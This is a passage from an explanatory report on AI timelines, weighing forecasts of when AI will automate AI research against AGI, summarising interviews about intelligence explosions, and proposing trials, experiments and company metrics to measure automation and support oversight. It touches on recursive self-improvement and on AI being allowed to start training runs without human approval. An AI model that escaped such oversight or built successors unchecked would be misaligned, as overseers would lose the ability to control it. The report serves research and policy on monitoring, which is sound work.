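In the model, AI also contributes to its own development before AGI. When the project replaced its *AI 2027* model, the new model predicted the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the AC, about five years later than the old one had. About two of those years came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point. In the project's calculations, early automation can therefore bring later milestones forward by years, but most of the estimates of its effect were still guesses when the project changed models.

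### How the dates have moved

The project's dates changed a lot within a year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. Their reasons included faster growth in METR's time horizons and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the update expected the AC slightly sooner than Lifland did and TED-AI later, so the order was the same but the gap was longer.

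The August medians were slightly earlier again. From then on, the forecasts also assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then responded to METR's report on Anthropic in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Lifland's median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. An author at the top of the TED-AI range expects both milestones by the end of 2027, so the gap between automated research and AGI, as the project defines it, could be only months.

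Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability-index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
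| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods behind these dates rely heavily on data about one company, so the forecasts may be less independent than their apparent agreement suggests. Several use METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If the low end of METR's range is right, AI's contribution would be much smaller and the SAR would probably come later.

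Even the project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The authors got their earliest date, February 2027, by keeping only the simulations in which this happened. Those simulations also tend to have unusually rapid growth in AI's abilities. The date moved later when the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because that implied slower growth between May and November. The authors published quickly and warned of possible errors, but they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn their main conclusions.

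In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. If companies make no effort to slow down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if they still had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI or ASI, the same sequence the AI Futures Project describes. But he also calls the SAR a form of superintelligence, so in his terms superintelligence could arrive before what the AI Futures Project calls AGI.

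Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. He cites OpenAI and Google data on AI's performance in real work at the two companies. Between June and October, the length of OpenAI's internal research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. Naam argues that benchmarks tend to consist of tidy tasks with clear answers, while real research is messier.

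Naam's evidence is a good reason to expect later dates for automated research, particularly at OpenAI. It conflicts less directly with METR's report, since he uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail on real tasks. It also doesn't help much in predicting whether automated research or AGI will come first. If messy work holds AI back, it may delay AGI as well, because most jobs are messy.

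### Forecasts that date only one event

In *Automating AI Research*, an essay from the spring of 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of automated research at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% for 2027. By automated research he means that a leading model could train its own successor without human involvement. He expects someone to demonstrate this with a smaller model within a year or two of the essay.

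Clark argues that AI has mostly advanced through patient engineering. People make a system larger, find out what breaks, fix it and repeat, with only an occasional new idea as important as the transformer. AI can already do much of that engineering, so he thinks it could advance its own development without being very creative. He gives 2027 a lower probability because AI has not yet shown the unusual insight that research sometimes needs. If automated research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

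His argument suggests that a system could automate AI research without being especially general, which fits the first-step view. But he gives no date for AGI or ASI in the essay, and his 60% is compatible with AGI arriving before, after or at the same time as automated research.

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is even less informative about the order, because it is a target rather than a probability and OpenAI gives no matching date for AGI. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They think AI research may well be automated before most other work, but they don't say when the other work would be automated. METR's simpler model puts 99% automation of AI research at about 2032, but it covers only the period before a SAR.

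Other forecasts date AGI but not automated research. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, found that the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is fairly close to TED-AI, so the experts and the AI Futures Project disagree by about two decades on when similar events will happen. Both groups could still expect AGI and automated research to arrive in the same order.

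On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Clark's date for automated research falls between these two versions of AGI. Another Metaculus question is how long superintelligence will take to follow AGI, but it covers only the time after AGI, so the answer can't show whether automated research came before it.

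| Forecast | Automated research | AGI or something close | Does it imply an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR probably in 2027 | TED-AI: 35–65% chance before 2028 | Yes, automated research first |
| Mowshowitz | SAR: under 50% in 2027 | TED-AI or ASI soon after a SAR | Yes, automated research first |
| Chan and colleagues | Months-long projects by mid-2028 | No date | Only a tentative one, without dates |
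| METR's simpler model | 99% in about 2032 | No date | No |
| Clark | About 60% by the end of 2028 | No date | No |
| OpenAI | Target of March 2028 | No date | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No date | 2050, if before 2100 | No |
| Metaculus | No date | 2028 or 2032, depending on the definition | No |

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting underestimated AI most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. A good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take between six and 18 months. Still, 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, and a forecaster who underestimated progress on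 benchmarks could be right that the last steps to AGI will be slow.

### What 25 AI researchers expected

Interviews can show what researchers expect even when they don't give dates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

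The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the speedup could feed back on itself, and whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion. Seventeen researchers described a similar path, in which AI would get better at coding, take over parts of research while people set the direction, and eventually run whole research projects. One researcher at a leading company thought a model that was really good at coding would be most of the way to doing machine-learning research.

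Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and all but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Limits on computing power came up in 11 and limits on data in five. Field and colleagues give no single count of how many thought automated research could cause an intelligence explosion, but most seem to have thought it was possible, while many doubted that it would happen easily. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

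Company staff mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and having ideas, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas.

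The two groups also work in different surroundings. People at the companies said they often discussed self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. They had watched earlier objections fail as their own models improved. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crank. Some sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors and tend to attract believers. So a company researcher may know more about the latest models but have worse incentives for judging where they lead.

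The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They looked for people who had written about self-improvement or worked on related topics, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude did some of the sorting. The interviews took place before most of the events that led the AI Futures Project to change its dates.

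The researchers share an expectation that AI will progress from coding to AI research, but this sequence covers only stages of research and doesn't place AGI among them. The interviewers didn't ask for separate dates for AGI and automated research, and they defined automated research broadly, to include any AI that contributes meaningfully to new models. By that definition, automated research had arguably begun before any AGI.

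One participant, a startup founder, suggested that general ability might have to come before self-improvement. AI is very good at some things and poor at others, and a system can get stuck where it is weak. If those weaknesses shrank, the founder argued, AI could improve itself in every necessary respect at once. Some other participants expected coding skill to lead straight to automated research, in which case a system could start improving AI while it was still bad at much else.

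## What evidence would tell the answers apart?

To choose between the four views, researchers would most need to know two things. The first is how well AI does at unrelated work when it takes over AI research, which would show whether automated research or AGI came first. The second is how much slower AI would progress if researchers worked without it, which would show whether AI's work brought AGI or ASI forward. The most quoted figures, such as AI's share of new code, are poor evidence on both points.

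### What each view predicts

| Observation | First-step | Bridge | Both-stages | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability at other work when it takes over AI research | Still poor at many jobs | Human level or better at most cognitive tasks | Either | Either, or AI never takes over |
| Effect of automated research on unrelated work | Clear gains before AGI | Clear gains after AGI | Clear gains before and after | Small gains, or gains that stop short of AGI |
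| Slowdown if companies stop using AI for research | Large before AGI | Small before AGI, large after | Large before and after | Small, or large only in research that ends short of AGI |
| Start of AI-driven acceleration | Before broad human-level performance | After it | Before it, and continuing after | Never, or only briefly |
| Main source of ASI-level gains | No prediction | Automated research | Automated research | More compute, another cause, or no ASI |

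Researchers would have to measure how broad AI's abilities are repeatedly, from when AI takes over most AI research until people no longer contribute to it. If they tested only after AI had fully automated the research, they might find a system that was already general and conclude that AGI came first. But earlier systems might have done 90% of the research while they were still bad at most other jobs, which is all the first-step view requires.

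Faster AI research doesn't necessarily mean faster progress at other work. Cunningham and colleagues show that this depends on whether each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds as much to broad ability as the last. Suppose algorithms used to double in efficiency every six months, and each doubling added two points to an AI's score on a test of office work. If they now double every three months but each doubling adds only one point, the score still rises by four points a year. An AI company's training costs would fall much faster than before, but its customers would notice no change in the pace of improvement.

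Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration could also reach mathematics and most coding, because answers there are easy to check. AI getting better at mathematics would therefore be weak evidence that automated research was leading to AGI. Progress in teaching, negotiation or management would be a better test.

Until AGI arrives, the first-step and both-stages views predict nearly the same things, so some of these observations can't tell them apart. The "neither" view is hard to refute early, because its supporters can always say that automated research will stall later.

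It would also be hard to tell whether ASI came from research or from more chips, because companies will probably keep buying chips after AGI. One check would be to train a new model with the same amount of computing power used to train the first AGI. If the new model were far more capable, the improvement would have come from better methods or data, and researchers would still have to find out whether AI or people had produced them.

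### Why the most quoted measures help so little

An observation favours one view over another only if it is more likely under that view. Nearly everyone expects AI to write most of the code at AI companies before AGI, so seeing this happen would do little to tell the views apart. On the first-step view it is part of how AGI comes about, on the bridge view it is a useful product along the way, and on the neither view coding was never the main obstacle. METR's time horizons and the Epoch index have the same weakness, because all four views are consistent with both rising for years.

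Fast progress is no better as evidence. Burtsev points out that more chips or staff can produce it without any self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin long before anyone notices. In his model, the effect of a small extra improvement grows at a yearly rate of roughly

h(R − 1) / (1 + hRτ)

when R is close to 1. Here R is his reproduction number, h is the rate at which progress gets harder each year, and τ is the time in years before an improvement returns as a better research tool. If R is 1.1, h is 0.5 and τ is six months, the effect grows by only about 4% a year. The loop would already be amplifying itself, but no public chart would show it. Burtsev recommends measuring, over several generations of models, how much each improvement raises research productivity and how much harder the next one is to find.

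Measures of automation can also greatly overstate or understate how much has changed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a company could score highly on such measures while progress was still held up waiting for people to set the direction of research. If AI then learned to set the direction, progress could speed up dramatically while the scores rose only slightly.

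Staff numbers have a similar problem. A company that needs fewer researchers has probably automated some of their work, but automation doesn't always reduce the number it needs. Researchers can become more valuable as AI does the rest of the work, so a company might hire more of them until shortly before it needs none. It might also keep people on after AI could replace them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish research that AI could automate at no extra cost from research that companies have actually automated.

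### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies their starting odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one view than under the other. Suppose someone considers only the first-step and bridge views and gives each a 50% chance. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Observation | Chance if the first-step view is right | Chance if the bridge view is right | First-step view afterwards |
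|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes more than 80% of a company's code | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| AI fully automates AI research but fails at many other professions | 0.70 | 0.10 | 88% |

The code share gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. It makes almost no difference because it was very likely under either view. Full automation alongside failure elsewhere gives 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), or about 0.88. The chance isn't higher because a supporter of the bridge view might dispute the tests or the definition of AGI.

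Ten independent observations, each as weak as the code share, would raise the probability of the first-step view to only about 63%. Real observations would raise it less, because figures for code, pull requests and hours of agent use tend to rise together.

The 88% depends heavily on what the bridge view's supporters mean by AGI. By Aschenbrenner's definition, the system would already be AGI, so the observation hardly conflicts with the bridge view. If the probability of the observation under the bridge view were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the probability of the first-step view would rise only to 58%.

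Leaving out the other two views also makes the result look more decisive than it is. Suppose the person starts with 25% on each of the four:

| View | Chance of full automation alongside failure elsewhere | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First-step | 0.7 | 41% |
| Both-stages | 0.5 | 29% |
| Neither | 0.4 | 24% |
| Bridge | 0.1 | 6% |

If an AI does all AI research and fails at other work, the bridge view loses most of its support, but the first-step view is still less than 50% likely. The AI might go on to produce AGI, or it might be the best that its line of research can achieve. Researchers would have to examine how its work affects later models to find out which.

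### Testing AI on other work

Independent evaluators could test how broad an AI's abilities are without a company's private records, but they would need access to the company's newest models. Companies use these models for their own research before releasing them. If evaluators tested only public models, they might conclude that narrow AI had automated research when a much more general, unreleased model was doing the work.

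Evaluators should also keep the test tasks secret. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that tests taken from public sources can leak into training data, and a company that knows what is on a test can train for it. One solution is to write new tasks after a model has finished training. Using human judges who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work would avoid the problem of AI rating its own work.

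Evaluators could stop people from changing the definition of AGI afterwards by choosing several definitions in advance and reporting results for each. These might require AI to match the median person at most cognitive tasks, to match professionals at the 90th percentile, or to meet OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. If AI took over AI research after meeting the median-person standard but before meeting OpenAI's, that would count against the first-step view on the easier definition and against the bridge view on the harder one.

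Testing the abilities that most jobs share would also help. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested studying what prevents AI from automating real-world tasks, including how much data it needs, how well it generalises and whether it can keep learning. If automated research halved the practice AI needed to learn an unfamiliar job, AI might improve at hundreds of occupations, which would be much stronger evidence for the first-step view than a higher score in any one of them. If years of automated research left the amount of practice unchanged, that would be evidence for the neither view.

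### Research teams with and without AI

To test whether AI's research causes progress, a company could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If people with AI did better than AI alone, people would still be adding something, so the company would not have reached full automation. If people alone did as well as people with AI, AI would be making little difference.

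Researchers could then test the improved models on skills unrelated to the research. Suppose that after three months, teams with AI had raised a model's coding score by 10 points and teams without AI had raised it by five, while both had raised its teaching score by two. AI would have doubled progress in coding without speeding up progress in teaching. If this happened repeatedly before AGI, it would count against the first-step and both-stages views. If the teams with AI also made much faster progress in teaching, that would count against the claim that AI's research matters only after AGI, and against most forms of the neither view.

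Such a trial would be expensive, because skilled researchers cost a lot, and easy to get wrong. The results would depend on who takes part and which tasks they do, since AI working alone does best on well-defined problems and people add most to long, ambiguous ones. The company would have to assign projects before the researchers learned which group they were in. Otherwise, they might avoid doing certain tasks without AI, as developers did in METR's follow-up trial.

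The teams would also need equal computing budgets, because AI agents use chips that people could otherwise use for experiments. And the teams would have to keep their discoveries secret until the trial ended. If a team without AI could read about an improvement that AI had found, the trial would underestimate AI's effect.

Taking AI away from everyone for a month could have the opposite problem. Staff who have relied on AI for years may no longer know the code well enough to work without it, so research could become slower than if they had never used AI. A team that regularly works without AI would make a fairer comparison.

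Only AI companies could run the trial on frontier research, and they have reasons not to publish the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that if people working with AI clearly did better than AI alone, the result could undermine a company's claims about its autonomous agents. If AI did better alone, the public might worry about unemployment or an intelligence explosion.

### Experiments with a fixed supply of chips

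Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that existing data can't settle whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, and they propose experiments instead. They calculate that their central estimates of r could all fall below 1 under a common assumption about how much research depends on computing power.

One experiment would measure how much of the progress in software comes from better data. Researchers could train models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data, then compare the computing power each needs to reach the same score. Here is an invented result:

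| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 100 units | 20 units |
| New algorithm | 50 units | 10 units |

The new algorithm makes training twice as efficient, and the new data make it five times as efficient. Real results like these would make Ho and Whitfill think a software intelligence explosion less likely. They would weaken the bridge view most if the better data had come from human experts or customers, because AI researchers in a data centre might not be able to produce more such data. They would weaken it much less if AI had generated the data itself.

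Ho and Whitfill also propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. If researchers with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many useful improvements, millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress without new chips, as the fastest versions of the bridge view require. If those with fewer chips found almost nothing, adding AI researchers would help little until the company had more computing power.

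These experiments are most informative if a discovery made in a small model also works in a large one. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale are roughly the ones that need the most computing power to find and confirm. Universities can run small experiments, but only a few companies have enough chips to check the results at frontier scale. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this and doubt that experiments will completely settle the question.

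Existing records are a poor substitute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) based its inconclusive estimate on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Most of that data comes from before AI did much of the research.

The best experiment would randomly vary both the number of researchers and their computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI workers instead of people, which would be cheaper and closer to the situation being studied. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or twice both.

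Suppose managers answered 10%, 15% and 100%. That would suggest extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips, which would count against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. An answer of 80% for extra researchers would support one. But the managers would be guessing about situations they may never have experienced.

These experiments test how far automated research could take AI with the chips available. None of them can show whether AGI or automated research comes first. They would therefore be most useful for judging the bridge and both-stages views, and the version of the neither view in which chips matter more than research.

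### What companies could report

Researchers also need to know how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues use these shares to estimate the return to research. On a path of steady growth, the return is

g_A / (S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K)

where g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The other three growth rates are for staff (L), computing for experiments (E) and computing for AI workers (K), and each S is that item's share of research spending. If algorithmic efficiency, staff and experiments all triple each year and AI labour is negligible, the return is 1.

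Cunningham and colleagues found no data on AI labour's share. If spending on AI labour were large and growing quickly, companies would be putting in much more effort for the same progress, so the return on that effort would be lower. The shares below are invented, and AI labour is assumed to grow tenfold a year while everything else triples.

| AI labour's share of research spending | Return to research |
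|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.75 |

A return well below 1 would count against the idea that research done by AI could keep accelerating without more chips. But the formula assumes steady growth, which would end if AI progress took off. It also treats spending on each item as a guide to what that item contributes, so if a company overestimated its AI agents and spent too much on them, the formula would overstate their importance.

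Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics in all, several of which would help to date the automation of AI research. Companies hold nearly all the data:

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of research spending | The share rises | Chips may cost more, or training runs may be larger |
| Uses of computing power | Internal AI agents get more of it | More efficient agents need less |
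| How researchers spend their time | They spend more of it directing and checking AI | Company priorities may have changed |
| AI's part in major decisions | Staff adopt AI's recommendations largely unchanged | Staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations |
| What AI may do without approval | AI can start large training runs | People may approve requests without reading them |

The metrics would be more informative together. If AI had permission to start training runs and made most of the major decisions, and researchers had little to do except read summaries, AI would probably have taken over the research. An independent test of the same AI's ability at other work would then show whether automated research or AGI had come first, which the metrics can't show on their own.

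Companies could also define tasks differently, or understate automation because they fear government intervention. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that outside organisations run the surveys with standard questions, and that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry totals. Outsiders can already estimate some figures, such as staff numbers, from public sources. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the public records of leading open-source AI projects to compare human review of code with signs of AI use.

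Chan and colleagues find that current laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. They want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and auditors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* adds that Anthropic has published several metrics without proposing thresholds at which they would trigger limits. Supporters of the four views could also set thresholds by saying in advance which results would change their minds, which would make it harder for them to reinterpret the results later.

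### Could anyone measure the five-level scale?

In September 2026, researchers in China proposed their five-level scale, which ends with AI that builds its own successors. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, more and more AI scientists there see self-improvement as a promising path to AGI, although they generally don't picture a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software. Their position is close to the causal part of the first-step view.

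The bottom of the scale is fairly easy to measure. Records of researchers' time, together with surveys about major decisions, would show whether people still led most of the work.

The top needs a strict test, since an AI could "build" a successor just by running a training program that people had written. A better test would be to give the AI a fixed supply of chips and no human help, then check whether its successor was more capable than a model trained with the same computing power by the old methods. The successor would also have to be able to repeat the process, because the first gain might have come from a few easy improvements that people hadn't yet made.

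The levels between these extremes would be harder to measure, because a company can be at different levels for different work, as Anthropic already is. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, describes a similar scale from Anthropic. It starts with people writing all the code, moves through chatbots and coding agents to agents that delegate to other agents, and ends with agents that design their own successors. The survey places AI much further along in carrying out research than in choosing problems, so any single level would depend on how much weight the assessor gave to each.

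A company could instead report how much of its work is at each level, with separate figures for doing research, checking it and making decisions. Outside assessors could grade a random sample of projects to check the company's figures. The assessors would need to keep the definitions of the levels fixed from year to year, or the company might appear to move up a level only because the wording had changed.

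Even with good measurements, a level describes only AI's part in AI development, not how well the system does anything else. If AI reached the top level while still failing at many other professions, that would count against the bridge view. If it met an agreed definition of AGI while people still did most of the research, that would count against the first-step view. If AI built several generations of successors that were no better at other work, the neither view would look more likely.
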